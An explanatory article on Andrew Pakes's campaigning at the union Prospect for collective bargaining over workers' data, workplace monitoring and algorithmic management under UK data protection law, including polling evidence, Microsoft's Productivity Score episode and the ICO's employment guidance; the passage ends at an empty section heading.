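# Andrew Pakes on AI and workers' data: his work at Prospect and in Parliament

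## Andrew Pakes, Prospect and the law on workers' data

Andrew Pakes is the Labour and Co-operative Member of Parliament for Peterborough, in the east of England. Before he won the seat in July 2024, he led the work on digital technology at Prospect, a British trade union for engineers, scientists, managers and other specialists. He focused on the data that employers gather about their staff and the software that uses it to make decisions, and argued that unions should negotiate over both, as they do over pay.

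Pakes is known for calling data the "new frontline" of workers' rights. He used the phrase in March 2021 in Prospect's *Workers must be consulted on the use of AI*, a statement welcoming an AI strategy from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British unions belong. He also called on employers to tell workers when they are being monitored, consult them before introducing the technology, and be open enough about algorithms that staff can challenge the results.

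Pakes (2020) had set out the idea a year earlier in *Why Big Data is becoming the front line*. He argued that employers increasingly use data to recruit, promote, discipline and reward people, often in ways that those people can neither see nor question. If so, rights over the data matter in much the same way as rights over hours or dismissal. Public debate about privacy had mostly left out the workplace, and Pakes contrasted the outcry over facial recognition in public places with how little was said about monitoring at work.

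### Prospect

Prospect's *Annual report 2018* (2019) puts the union's membership at around 144,000 at the end of 2018, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) puts it at 157,000 at the end of 2023. By December 2025 the total had passed 160,000. Its branches cover air traffic controllers, nuclear workers at Sellafield, archaeologists and staff at the Met Office and BT, and its Bectu sector covers film, television and theatre. It also has a fast-growing branch for tech workers, and in 2023 it represented members during restructuring at some big technology companies. The union tries to attract people who work in software, data analysis and AI through its programme page, *Future of work, technology and data*.

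That membership largely explains the union's position. Many Prospect members build these systems or work in industries that depend on them, so trying to stop the technology would put their jobs at risk. Pakes called them "pro-technology" and wrote that they did not want the union to be a barrier, but wanted a say in how employers introduce and use new tools. Prospect also represents managers, some of whom presumably use dashboards that show data about other members.

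According to Pakes, the members lacked trust in their own employers. Prospect surveyed more than 7,000 of them, and 48% had little or no confidence that they knew what data their employer collected about them, while 34% had little or no confidence that the employer used it for appropriate purposes. These figures measure unease rather than the amount of monitoring, and they cover only Prospect's members, although Pakes opened his article by speaking of "half of workers".

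Prospect is an employer and holds a large amount of sensitive data, so the data protection rules it urges others to follow also apply to it. Pakes was its data protection officer, responsible for overseeing its compliance, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Staff and representatives reported eighteen data breaches that year. Most were minor, and the most common kind involved emails. Prospect referred three serious breaches to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which took no action.

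A much larger incident came after Pakes had left Prospect, when a cyberattack in June 2025 compromised data the union held on its members. Its membership records include bank details, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability and religious belief. That December, the ICO (2025) and the regulators of Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man opened a joint investigation into the union's security and how it told people about the breach. The ICO stressed that it had not concluded that Prospect broke the law. Prospect (2025) replied the same day that it had informed the ICO soon after the incident and had shared its full investigation report.

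### Pakes's career

Sources give different titles for Pakes's job at Prospect. In its report for 2018, Prospect listed him as director of communications and research, with a seat on the senior management team. He signed his February 2020 article as research director, and a blog post that September, *Collective voices on data* (2020), as communications and research director. These look like longer and shorter names for the same job. HR Magazine, which ranked him 15th on its list of influential thinkers in 2021, said he was responsible for legal services, policy, equality, learning and recruitment as well as technology.

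It is unclear when Pakes became a deputy general secretary, one of the officials directly below the union's leader. His speaker's biography for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2023* lists him as both deputy general secretary and research director. Prospect's annual report for the same year still lists him as director of communications and research, and names other people as deputies. He may have been promoted late in the reporting year, or the union may have used the two titles loosely.

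By 2023 he also sat on two groups outside the union. One was the AI expert panel of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The other was the TUC's AI working group, in which member unions share information and draw up a common policy. His membership does not show what he argued for in either group. An undated TechTarget profile also lists him as a visiting fellow at the Digital Futures at Work Research Centre, an academic centre in Britain.

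Pakes had already stood for Parliament in 2010 and 2015, and had advised Labour's shadow cabinet on the environment in between. In July 2022 Labour members in Peterborough chose him as their candidate, according to LabourList's *Our rundown of Labour parliamentary selections over the weekend* (2022). He kept his job at Prospect. On 4 July 2024 he took the seat from the Conservatives by 13,418 votes to 13,300, a majority of 118, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Peterborough on 4 July 2024*.

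So for the last two years of his advocacy at the union, he was also a Labour candidate. In June 2023 LabourList, a news site for party supporters, ran a comment piece in which he praised Labour for attending to "real AI threats". In another, on the site of the Labour-aligned group Progress, he criticised the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for leaving workers out of an international summit on AI. He was also a candidate when he gave evidence to MPs in 2023. His views on workers' data predate the candidacy by more than two years, so it cannot explain them, but it may have affected how he compared the parties' policies.

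Much of the record of this work comes from Prospect, which had every reason to present its campaign favourably, and it is often impossible to tell which parts were Pakes's. For example, the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body that worked with Prospect on the union's December 2020 data protection guidance, named him as one of several contributors, along with the specialists Christina Colclough and Phoebe Moore and the consultancy AWO (IFOW, 2020). Pakes spoke for the union when Computer Weekly covered its 2021 bargaining guide, but he may not have written the guide. A few pieces carry his own name, including a report for two centre-left organisations outside the union (Pitts and Pakes, 2022). Independent research is scarcer. *What do data rights do for workers* (Dencik, 2024) draws on union documents and interviews with 15 British unions, which makes it a useful check on Prospect's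 own account.

### Monitoring, management and the UK GDPR

*Workplace monitoring*, which critics prefer to call "surveillance", is the collection of data on what workers do. For example, an employer might log every keystroke on a home worker's laptop or track its vans by GPS.

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software and data to do managers' work, such as hiring, allocating tasks, rating performance or disciplining staff. In 2020 Pakes gave the example of call centres, where software can score each worker's tone, mood and success in pleasing customers. UNI Global Union, an international federation that includes Prospect, had reported a case in which such scores went into staff appraisals although they were inaccurate and discriminatory. Monitoring often supplies the data for algorithmic management, but either can exist without the other. For example, an employer may film workers without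 anyone analysing the footage, or use a program that draws up rotas from sales forecasts and very little data about the workers.

The main British law on workers' data is the *UK GDPR*, the version of the European regulation that the United Kingdom kept after Brexit and has since amended. It covers any information about an identifiable person, at work or elsewhere. For example, an employer that uses door passes to log who enters the office, and when, must have a lawful basis for keeping the log, tell staff what it is for, hold no more data than that purpose needs and delete the data when it is no longer needed. If the log was kept for fire safety and a manager now wants to use it to find out who arrives late, the employer has to justify the new use.

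Consent is a weak legal basis for an employer to use workers' data. The law counts consent only if the person gives it freely, which means being able to refuse without suffering for it, and few people feel free to refuse whoever pays their wages. Social Europe's *Workers' rights*, an article on the monitoring tools that spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, reported that many employees had to accept them or risk their jobs. People can also withdraw consent at any time, so it is impractical for an employer to rely on it for payroll or security systems.

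Employers therefore tend to rely on other grounds. They may need the data to carry out the employment contract or to meet a legal duty, or they may claim a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the worker's interests and rights. None of these grounds requires the worker's agreement. Workers are protected instead by tests of necessity and fairness, which the employer is the first to apply.

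An employer has to show its reasoning in a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), which an organisation must write before processing personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Suppose a warehouse plans to replace its clocking-in cards with face scans. It must first describe the system, explain why a less intrusive method would not do, identify the risks to staff and set out how it will reduce them. It must also seek the views of the people affected, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". Unions see those two words as a chance to be consulted, but an employer can take them as a reason not to consult. In September 2020 Pakes wanted the ICO to be much clearer about the role of workers in these assessments.

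Individual workers have the right to make a *subject access request*, a formal request for a copy of the data that an organisation holds on them. An engineer who has missed a promotion could use one to obtain her ratings and the emails in which managers discussed her, normally within a month. Prospect itself answered 15 such requests in 2023. The engineer would receive only her own data, not her colleagues', so she may learn her score without finding out whether the system gives lower scores to part-time workers.

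A *solely automated decision* is one with legal or similarly significant effects on a person and no meaningful human involvement. If an online test rejects every job applicant below a cut-off before a recruiter opens any files, each rejection is a solely automated decision, and the applicant can contest it and ask for a person to look again. Human involvement is meaningful if a recruiter reads the files and sometimes overrules the score, but it should not count as meaningful if the recruiter just clicks "confirm" two hundred times an hour. An outsider would struggle to tell these two cases apart.

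### Recognition and bargaining

The remaining terms come from industrial relations. *Union recognition* means that an employer accepts a union as the body that negotiates for a group of its staff. Most employers that recognise a union do so voluntarily, but a union can also seek recognition through a legal process if an employer refuses. Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were using this process in late 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two other unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied on their behalf on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a state body that handles such disputes. As of 1 December, the laboratory's London staff were soon to vote, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

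Access only lets a union talk to staff and invite them to join, so it gives a union less than recognition does. Prospect won access at two technology companies in the same autumn, though neither deal obliges the company to negotiate. Meta let the union speak to about 5,000 British employees, according to Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union*. Google opened its British offices to the union's recruiters after a change in the law, according to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

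In *collective bargaining*, an employer and a union it recognises negotiate terms of work for everyone in the group. It usually concerns money. In early 2023, Prospect secured £1,500 towards living costs for its members at BT who earned £50,000 or less, and later that year it secured a 7% rise in the pay bill. Unions can also bargain over data. When the Environment Agency, a public body, introduced tracking in its vehicles, its unions negotiated a "privacy switch" that workers could use when they were not on business. UNI Global Union has negotiated a *right to disconnect*, which is a right not to be contacted or expected to work outside working hours, with the telecoms companies Telefónica and Orange. A *technology agreement* is broader, and sets out how an employer will introduce, use and review new technology at a workplace.

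Under the Environment Agency deal, a driver did not have to object to a manager alone or prove that the tracker broke the law. This is why bargaining appeals to Pakes and Prospect, but it depends on the employer recognising a union. Staff whose employer recognises no union can only request access to their data, complain to the regulator and take part in whatever consultation the employer thinks appropriate.

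## The case for bargaining over data at work

Pakes's case begins with the power that data gives employers over people's careers. In *Whose data is it anyway?* (2021), he argued that software could now even hire and fire people, often with little or no human accountability. He later told MPs that employers were increasingly using data from door passes, emails and tracking software to discipline people, according to Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023).

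Prospect's polls suggested that workers seldom know what data their employers hold on them, and Pakes thought that many employers understood little more. Most British companies that use monitoring software buy it, often from American or Chinese suppliers, and Pakes cited a database of more than 500 such products. Suppliers can also add functions after the sale. His example was Microsoft's Office 365, which gained a "productivity score" that showed managers how busy their teams were, until Microsoft backed down.

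Pakes thought individual privacy rights too weak for the workplace, where few people can freely refuse consent. These rights also miss unfairness that shows up only across a group, which a worker could hardly discover from her own file. In one call centre that UNI Global Union reported on, the scoring software worked badly on women's voices and marked down ethnic minority accents, according to Prospect's *Digital technology* (2021), a guide for its workplace representatives.

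Pakes therefore wanted "collective data rights", which workers would exercise together through a union. In an October 2020 article for the Royal Society of Arts, he compared bargaining over data to bargaining over pay and to the way unions had raised standards of physical safety.

Bargaining over data is more like bargaining over safety than over pay. A union can settle pay once a year, but a monitoring system changes whenever the supplier updates it or a manager thinks of a new use for the data. Safety law is designed for changing risks. An employer that recognises a union must consult the union's safety representatives about the health effects of new technology, as Collins and Atkinson explain in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain* (2023). Data protection law creates no such representative. The union Unite has tried to fill this gap by negotiating an agreement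 that provides for "new technology representatives", according to Dencik and colleagues.

Pakes did not want unions to oppose the technology outright. He wrote in 2020 that the tools were too diverse for that, and that a tool that was reasonable in one job could be an intrusion in another. He went further before MPs, answering "Absolutely" when the Conservative MP Damian Collins asked whether he accepted the monitoring of employees' output and performance in principle, provided that it followed agreed criteria and the employer was open about it.

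He also argued that consultation makes technology work better, because the people who do a job know which problems need solving. He told the committee that in more productive countries, higher levels of automation went together with more worker participation. That may be true, but he named no study, and those countries differ from Britain in many other ways.

### The method in the 2021 guide

Prospect published the guide in December 2021. It names no author but lists Pakes as the contact for questions. Its premise is that representatives need to ask what the technology is for, who it affects and what happens when it goes wrong, much as they would with any other change at work, but do not need to understand it in depth.

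Several outside partners shaped the method. The Institute for the Future of Work, which had helped with Prospect's DPIA guide, also worked with the union on a pilot project to bring data into collective bargaining. By the end of 2021, Prospect had run a first training course for representatives. Christina Colclough, another contributor to the guide, helped develop WeClock, an app that lets workers record data about their working day. Pakes says Prospect also exchanged ideas with unions abroad through UNI Global Union. Many of the same people helped write, promote or review each other's work, so their praise is not independent evidence that the method succeeds.

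The method has four parts: consult, negotiate, challenge and organise.

*Consult* mostly means taking part in a data protection impact assessment. The ICO divides the process into nine steps, from deciding whether an assessment is needed to reviewing it regularly. In *Data Protection Impact Assessments* (November 2020), Prospect asked employers to involve representatives before introducing or changing a system, and preferably while still choosing what to buy. At that stage the employer can still decide to collect less data, keep it for a shorter time or use a different product. Prospect also wanted periodic reviews, because employers may put a system to new uses, and a system that learns from data may change its behaviour.

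The representative's questions follow the same course. The representative asks why the employer wants the data, where it comes from and how the employer will use it. They also ask what risks the employer has identified for individuals and for the workforce as a group, whether another company processes the data, and whether any of it goes overseas. For automated systems, Prospect adds questions about what result the software is designed to maximise, how it affects different groups of workers and who maintains it. If a reluctant employer has no DPIA, the representative asks why, and if it has decided not to consult the union, they ask whether it will disclose its reasons.

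*Negotiate* means turning the answers into commitments, ideally in a technology agreement. Prospect took its four steps from work by the Institute for the Future of Work and another union, Community. The two sides identify the technology and its purpose, assess its effects on work, consult meaningfully on them and agree an action plan. A good agreement would involve the union from planning and procurement to review, perhaps through a standing committee. It would also restrict the use of data beyond its original purpose, let workers challenge decisions, and provide retraining for people whose jobs change.

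A technology agreement goes well beyond a data protection impact assessment because the union can negotiate over the job itself. An employer could assess the risks to personal data flawlessly and still introduce a system that makes everyone's job more tiring and less skilled.

*Challenge* covers campaigns and legal action when talks fail. In 2020, for example, Prospect launched a petition against the monitoring functions in Office 365. A union can also use equality law, or complain to the Central Arbitration Committee if an employer that recognises the union withholds information needed for bargaining. *Organise* means holding meetings, collecting members' experiences and using the issue to recruit their colleagues. Prospect sees this as strengthening the other three, because an employer has more reason to listen to a branch that can show its members care.

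### GPS tracking of lone workers

Pakes gave MPs the example of GPS tracking. Prospect represents people who work alone, outdoors or in risky places. If one of them stops answering the radio, it is in everyone's interest to know where they are, and Prospect has accepted tracking for that purpose. But it has often told employers that it does not want the same data used in performance reviews. Pakes imagined a manager remarking that Mr Collins seemed to spend a lot of time in the same café each lunchtime.

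Suppose an agency wants to track the phones of inspectors who visit farms alone. The union representative starts by asking for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). If the purpose is to find an inspector who has had an accident, she asks whether the phone needs to send its location all day or only when someone misses a check-in. She also asks who can see the map and how long the agency keeps the records. She then takes the answers to the members and negotiates terms that let the agency look up a location in an emergency, but require it to delete routine records within days and bar it from using them in appraisals or disciplinary cases.

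A year later, a manager notices that one inspector makes fewer visits than the others and asks for his location history. Data protection law would already make this difficult. The ICO's guidance, *Data protection and monitoring workers*, says an employer should first identify a new lawful basis and establish that the new use is necessary and proportionate. An employer with a good lawyer might be able to do that. With the agreement, the representative can point to the clause that rules out the use, without having to argue about proportionality.

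The weakness of Pakes's example is that it depends on the employer keeping its word. An official of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) told researchers that such agreements are not legally binding, so an employer can drop one that no longer suits it. Brand, Dencik and Murphy (2023), in *The Datafied Workplace and Trade Unions in the UK*, report that officials from the CWU and the transport union TSSA had received false assurances about vehicle trackers. CWU members had relied on those assurances when they voted on an agreement. A Prospect official described surveillance that an employer had justified as van security and then used to track where staff were. Pakes's example requires employers to keep safety and performance separate, which these officials had seen employers fail to do.

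### What the union says it achieved

The guide includes about a dozen cases from Prospect and other unions. These are the union's own accounts, chosen to encourage representatives, and they vary a good deal in what they show.

At BT, Prospect members set up a data rights sub-committee to concentrate their expertise on new systems. Prospect says the sub-committee obtained "useful assurances and rules" about monitoring data and about the use of machine learning to redesign workflows. The union does not describe the rules, and says important issues remained unresolved. Still, unlike a single round of talks, a standing committee can follow a system as it changes.

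Northumbrian Water and its unions agreed to introduce vehicle tracking with an app that gave drivers full access to their own data. A driver accused of speeding or idling could check the record. Prospect's short account does not make clear whether the agreement limited what managers could do with the data.

The Animal and Plant Health Agency, a government body, introduced software that told field staff which farms to visit and in what order. Staff had previously decided this themselves. Prospect's branch worried that managers would also use the software to monitor performance, but the agency abandoned it because it was less efficient than letting staff plan their own visits. This was hardly a bargaining victory, but it supports Pakes's other claim, that people who do a job often know more about it than whoever sells the software, and consulting them first might have saved the agency money.

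When the Maritime and Coastguard Agency wanted its surveyors to work more flexibly and be easier to contact, Prospect tied its agreement to significantly higher pay for professional staff. Natural Resources Wales consulted unions on a system for locating remote workers in an emergency, and they welcomed it. At the Environment Agency, the guide reports only that unions had "sought to negotiate" the "privacy switch" for leased cars, but Dencik and colleagues report that Prospect and Unison secured an agreement on surveillance in the agency's vans.

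Prospect also cites a legal case in which it won a settlement for a member in 2019, over an online test the Home Office had used to assess applicants for promotion. The union states in the guide that an employment tribunal had ruled the test indirectly discriminatory on grounds of race and age. It cites a report from a barristers' chambers, with a headline about a group of claims that settled for more than £1 million three days into a hearing.

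None of these accounts includes figures on outcomes, such as whether disciplinary cases fell or staff trusted the system more. The best evidence that bargaining can change the software itself comes from another union, the GMB. According to Collins and Atkinson, the delivery company Hermes agreed with the GMB to reprogram its automated payment system so that drivers would receive at least the minimum wage and get their bonuses without having to claim them. The agreement also gave workers a way to challenge automated decisions. But Collins and Atkinson concluded that it was unclear how many British agreements covered new technology, or how well those agreements worked.

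### The duty to consult

Representatives who ask to see a DPIA need to know whether the employer has to involve them, but the guide is inconsistent. One passage refers to consultation "in some cases", another to "most cases", and a third sets out a duty to inform and consult "in all cases where workers' data is extracted". Taken literally, the third would require an employer to consult the union even before routine processing such as running the payroll.

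The law is weaker than that. Article 35 of the UK GDPR covers only high-risk processing, and Article 35(9) says that "Where appropriate, the controller shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives". The employer, as controller, initially decides whether seeking views is appropriate. If it is, the employer must seek them but need not follow them. It can also limit consultation to protect commercial interests or security.

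In its 2020 guide to DPIAs, Prospect quoted Article 35(9) from "the controller" onwards, leaving out the opening words "Where appropriate", although they appear in a box on the same page. Pakes gave MPs a similarly strong reading, saying that data subjects "must be consulted", either directly or, where that was impracticable, through their representatives. Article 35(9) contains no test of practicability. Because it refers to workers "or" their representatives, an employer could send staff a questionnaire and never speak to the union.

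Prospect's view of what counts as high risk is better supported. It argues that using personal data to make decisions about workers, for example on performance, will usually qualify. The ICO's possible examples include keystroke monitoring, biometric data and monitoring that may lead to financial loss, such as performance management. Most of the systems that worry Prospect's members would therefore need a DPIA, though an ordinary staff list would not.

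The ICO's guidance on consultation is weaker than the guide's strongest claim but stronger than the wording of the law. The ICO says employers planning to monitor workers "should" seek and document the views of staff or their representatives, such as unions, unless there is a good reason not to. Employers who decide against it should record and explain that decision. The ICO uses "must" for carrying out a DPIA for high-risk processing, so its choice of "should" here is probably deliberate. A representative who tells a manager that the law always requires consultation may lose the argument. She would do better to ask for the employer's written reason for thinking consultation inappropriate, which is already one of Prospect's questions.

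Employment law offers other routes. In organisations with at least 50 employees, 2% of the workforce (and no fewer than 15 people) can require the employer to negotiate arrangements for informing and consulting employees. If they cannot agree, standard rules require the employer to consult "with a view to reaching agreement" on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. This duty is stronger than the one in Article 35(9). Collins and Atkinson nevertheless consider consultation a weak form of influence, because the employer still makes the decision.

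Unions also lack the legal backing to bargain over data "just like" pay. Under the law in 2023, a union that won recognition through the statutory process gained a right to negotiate on pay, hours and holidays. That right covered an algorithm that set pay rates or shifts, but not one that chose recruits, allocated tasks or triggered disciplinary action. An employer could agree to discuss those too, and a union could threaten to strike if the employer refused, but the employer still did not have to reach an agreement.

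### Data rights and workers' power

Some researchers who share Pakes's concern about monitoring doubt that data rights are the right place to start. Dencik and colleagues interviewed senior union officials in 2021, including one from Prospect, and found that data rights were useful in some circumstances, particularly where a union had no collective agreement. But they argue that these rights mean little without workplace democracy, that is, real power for workers over how their workplace is run.

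Part of the problem, in their view, is that data protection law was written for individuals, mostly with citizens and consumers in mind, whereas labour law deals with workers' dependence on their employer for a living. A worker may learn exactly how an algorithm sets her targets but have no way to lower them. If a union spends its limited time on access requests and impact assessments, it may neglect the recruitment and organising that would give it the strength to get those targets lowered.

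They also worry that bargaining over a system gives it legitimacy. To negotiate safeguards, a union generally has to accept that the system is coming. Several officials did accept this, and one from Community said that trying to stop it would let members down. Another interviewee warned that by getting involved, "you are sort of sanctioning its use rather than resisting it". An employer could then tell unhappy staff that their own union had approved the software. The same interviewee also thought that being involved might give the union more control from the start.

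The researchers contrast Britain with countries where workers have stronger institutions. In Germany and Austria, works councils, which represent employees within a company, can veto some uses of technology. British unions have no such power, and collective bargaining covers only about a quarter of employees, according to OECD figures that Collins and Atkinson cite. The officials' accounts of broken assurances also suggest that written safeguards do little to help a weak union. The study is less persuasive on whether data rights actually distract unions or make bad systems look acceptable, because it relies on what officials said in a single year and does not follow any workplace over time.

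In September 2020, before the study appeared, Pakes complained that much of the debate about data concerned individual privacy, and said it was "time to get organised about data". He cited Bayard Rustin, the American trade unionist who organised the 1963 March on Washington, to argue that civil rights also needed economic rights such as good work. Prospect's guide likewise presents a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as a way to start bargaining and a reason for people to join the union. The unnamed Prospect official in the study called the lack of "labour dialogue or social partnership" in Britain the biggest challenge, and said that unions had to be realistic about workplaces without collective bargaining.

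This answers the charge of distraction well where a union is already established. The sub-committee of BT's branch used data rights to organise, so the branch did not have to choose between the two. The answer is weaker elsewhere. Staff with no recognised union might join one because of the issue, as Prospect hopes, but the guide gives no figures on how many have.

The charge that bargaining legitimises bad systems is harder to answer. Pakes's GPS example includes a refusal, but only of one use of the data. The guide contains much more advice on making a system fairer than on when a branch should reject one altogether, and his reply to Damian Collins left room for performance monitoring if the criteria were agreed. This approach may be the only realistic one for members who build or manage such systems, but a call-centre worker might want her union to reject software that scores her mood.

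Prospect's wider programme comes closer to what Dencik and colleagues want. At the end of the guide, the union calls for a legal obligation to consult workers and for "co-determination", meaning that employers and workers would decide together how to develop and use technology. These changes would take an Act of Parliament, because no union branch could win them for the whole country through bargaining.

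## The dispute over monitoring and data protection law, 2019 to 2024

Collective agreements protect only the staff of employers that recognise a union. To help everyone else, Prospect needed the ICO to interpret data protection law more firmly, or Parliament to change it. From 2019 the union pressed for both, relying heavily on opinion polls to show that monitoring was common enough to need new rules.

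### The extent of monitoring

Prospect commissioned its first poll on the subject in 2020, when much of the country was working from home. It published the results in *Workers are not prepared for the future of working from home*, without naming the pollster or giving the sample size or polling dates. Pakes (2020) wrote in *Productivity in a pandemic* that the polling took place over the summer.

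Only 32% of workers had heard of keystroke monitoring or camera tracking. When working remotely, 66% said they would be uncomfortable with keystroke monitoring and 80% with cameras, and 48% thought monitoring software would damage their relationship with their manager. Because most of them had never heard of these tools, their answers are weak evidence of how workers respond to monitoring in practice.

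Of the remote workers, 32% said they would be more comfortable with monitoring software if unions or worker representatives took part in discussions about how to introduce it. That is modest support for the consultation Pakes proposed.

In the next poll, held between 19 and 22 October 2021, Opinium asked 2,424 UK workers about their experience of monitoring, according to BBC News' *'The way my boss monitored me at home was creepy'*. Prospect's *New protections needed to stop employer surveillance of remote workers* (2021) reported that 32% of workers said their employer monitored them, up from 24% in April. The share of home workers reporting webcam monitoring had risen from 5% to 13%. Among workers aged 18 to 34, 48% reported some kind of monitoring. BBC News gave the 32% as a share of home workers rather than of all workers, so it is not certain which group the figure describes.

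A sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the rise from 24% to 32% is probably not due to chance if the April sample was similar. The webcam figures are less certain because they come only from respondents who worked at home. Some of the increase may reflect greater awareness, since the press had covered the subject a good deal.

Pakes pointed out that polls of workers about monitoring miss anyone whose employer monitors them without their knowledge. Such polls can also overcount, because a worker may assume that an employer reads emails when it does not. The results also depend heavily on the question. A TUC official told MPs in 2023 that about 60% of workers in the federation's polling thought some form of monitoring took place in their workplace. That August, Survation asked 1,012 UK adults for the ICO whether a current or former employer had monitored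 them in any of nine ways, and 19% believed that one had (ICO, 2023). The TUC asked about monitoring in the respondent's workplace, while the ICO asked whether respondents had been monitored themselves and included people who were not working.

Monitoring of timekeeping or access to buildings was the most common form in the ICO's poll and also the least contentious. Of those who believed an employer had monitored them, 40% mentioned it, and 10%, or about 2% of all adults, mentioned screenshots or webcam footage. This suggests that webcam monitoring was unusual in the population as a whole. The 2% figure is consistent with Opinium's 13%, which covered only people working from home.

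Figures from employers are lower as well. YouGov found in 2020 that 12% of firms with remote staff, and 16% of larger ones, had software to track them and monitor their productivity, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO consults on employee monitoring*. These figures count firms rather than workers and leave out other monitoring, such as door passes.

Even the lowest of the workers' figures would mean millions of people, so Prospect had good reason to want clear rules. But the polls measured only how many people reported monitoring and how many disliked it, not how often it led to an unfair dismissal or a missed promotion, the harm that Pakes stressed most.

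Pakes was careless with a poll result in March 2022. He wrote in LabourList's *Surveillance isn't new* that 80% of UK workers believed employers should be banned from using webcams to monitor remote workers. He had added together two figures from Prospect's own release, which gave 52% for a ban and 28% for heavy regulation. Support for restrictions was still strong, as only 8% thought employers should be free to decide for themselves.

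In May 2023, Pakes told MPs that around a third of "our members" reported some form of digital monitoring or tracking. He cited no survey of members. The figure matches the 32% in Opinium's poll of UK workers in general, which he may have misdescribed. Prospect's members are mostly specialists and managers, and employers may not monitor them at the average rate.

### Microsoft's Productivity Score

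Microsoft launched Productivity Score in October 2020 as part of the office software that many employers already used. The tool scored each organisation out of 800, with up to 100 points in each of eight categories. Five categories measured how staff used the software, for example in meetings, messages and shared documents. The other three covered the condition of devices, networks and apps.

Critics were alarmed by a feature Microsoft had added in a preview version, rather than by the organisation's total. The feature showed users' names alongside what they had done over 28 days. According to Pakes, a manager could use such data to see how many emails a worker had sent, how many meetings they had scheduled and how long they took to reply to messages. The data researcher Wolfie Christl said the tool "normalises extensive workplace surveillance in a way not seen before", as quoted in The Independent's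 *Microsoft tool lets employers watch staff and award ‘productivity scores’*.

The Independent reported that Microsoft had enabled the tool by default, but Microsoft stressed that it was opt-in, according to Proctor (2020), in *ICO urged to protect workers from surveillance software*. Pakes described viewing individual workers' data as an option that an employer could enable, so the two accounts may refer to different parts of the tool.

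Prospect launched a petition asking Microsoft to turn the feature off by default, or at least to limit it to anonymous, aggregated data. On 1 December, Microsoft (2020) announced that it was removing user names and would show the five measures of staff activity only for the organisation as a whole. It also promised to make clearer in the software that the score measured an organisation's use of technology. The other three categories kept device identifiers, which Microsoft said technical staff needed to fix faults.

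Microsoft said it had never designed the tool to score individuals. That was true of the score itself, but the company also said the change would stop anyone from using the tool to monitor individual employees, which implies that such monitoring had been possible before.

Microsoft had therefore met the second of Prospect's demands, but there is no good evidence that the petition was the reason. The company credited "feedback" from the previous week and did not mention a union. Christl's criticism had reached the national press before Microsoft changed course. Pakes announced the petition in an article published in December, so it may have come just before Microsoft's decision, or after it. Later that month, Pakes (2020) claimed little in *We must fight for our digital rights in 2021*, crediting "unions and campaigners" with discovering what the tool could do.

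Pakes cited the episode to MPs in 2023 to argue that employers should review their impact assessments regularly.

### The campaign for new ICO guidance

Pakes (2023) writes in *Digital technology is changing how we work, we need new rights* that Prospect first called on the ICO to act in 2019. No one outside the union seems to have described that first call. The complaint was reasonable, since the ICO's code on employment practices dated from 2011, seven years before the GDPR took effect. Pakes said the code did not make clear that workers and their representatives had rights to be informed and involved when employers processed their data.

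Pakes read those rights more broadly than the law, which requires consultation only "where appropriate". At an online panel in June 2020, he said that an employer that had not consulted workers as part of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) had not done a DPIA at all, Computer Weekly reported in *Employees overwhelmingly hostile to workplace monitoring tech*.

Prospect used the attention on Microsoft to put its case to the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham. It announced on 10 December that it had written to her with the support of MPs and academics (Prospect, 2020). The union called on her to update the code and revise the guidance on DPIAs, with more emphasis on transparency, consent and union involvement. According to Proctor, the signatories also wanted employers to carry out a DPIA before introducing any monitoring software that used personal data.

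Chi Onwurah, Labour's shadow digital minister, signed the letter and became the most prominent parliamentary ally of Prospect's campaign. Kirsten Oswald of the Scottish National Party and Lina Dencik also signed, although Dencik's later research questioned how much data rights could do for workers without stronger unions.

The ICO asked for views on its employment guidance between August and October 2021 and received 144 written responses. The ICO's *Call for views on employment practices and data protection* (2021) reports that several unions stressed the importance of seeking workers' views in data protection impact assessments. The ICO declined to write a new code of practice because it said people might confuse it with a statutory code, and planned a collection of online guidance instead. In November 2021 Prospect asked the ICO to ensure that employers always consulted staff on monitoring,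 and the government to consider banning webcam monitoring in people's homes outside meetings and calls.

In October 2022 the ICO published draft guidance on monitoring. The ICO's *Consultation on draft employment practices and data protection* reports 38 responses, including 14 from employers and one from a trade union. The union was presumably Prospect, since Pakes wrote that it had responded. This was a low turnout for a campaign that described monitoring as the new frontline of workers' rights.

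The ICO's draft, *Employment practices* (2022), recommended that employers consult workers before introducing monitoring and involve them in the DPIA. Some respondents asked whether this was a legal requirement, and one objected that the burden of consultation might prevent monitoring altogether. The ICO replied that by "consulting" it had meant discussing the plans with workers and making them aware of what was coming. In the final version, it changed the description of a step in the DPIA to say that employers could "discuss" their plans with workers, rather than "consult workers".

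Unions could fairly see this as a retreat, since an employer can discuss a decision it has already made. But the change mattered less than it might have, because in the final guidance of October 2023 the ICO still told employers that they "should" seek workers' views. The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* (2023) defined "should" as something the regulator expects but the law does not require. An employer that takes another approach must be able to show that it also complies with the law. The ICO added that employers should involve workers early in their planning.

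The guidance was firmer on webcams. The ICO gave the example of an employer that discovers a few remote workers started later than they had recorded, and responds by letting senior managers see automatic webcam images of its staff. The ICO said this would probably break data protection law, because the employer could simply check when people logged on and ask them to explain any discrepancies. Prospect had wanted a ban, but the guidance gave representatives a strong argument against one of the practices that workers disliked most.

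It is uncertain how far the campaign brought this about. The ICO said new guidance was needed because of changes in the law, technology and working life, including the pandemic, and it might have updated the 2011 code anyway. Prospect had wanted a clear duty to consult, but got an official statement that consultation was good practice.

### Pakes's demands for new laws

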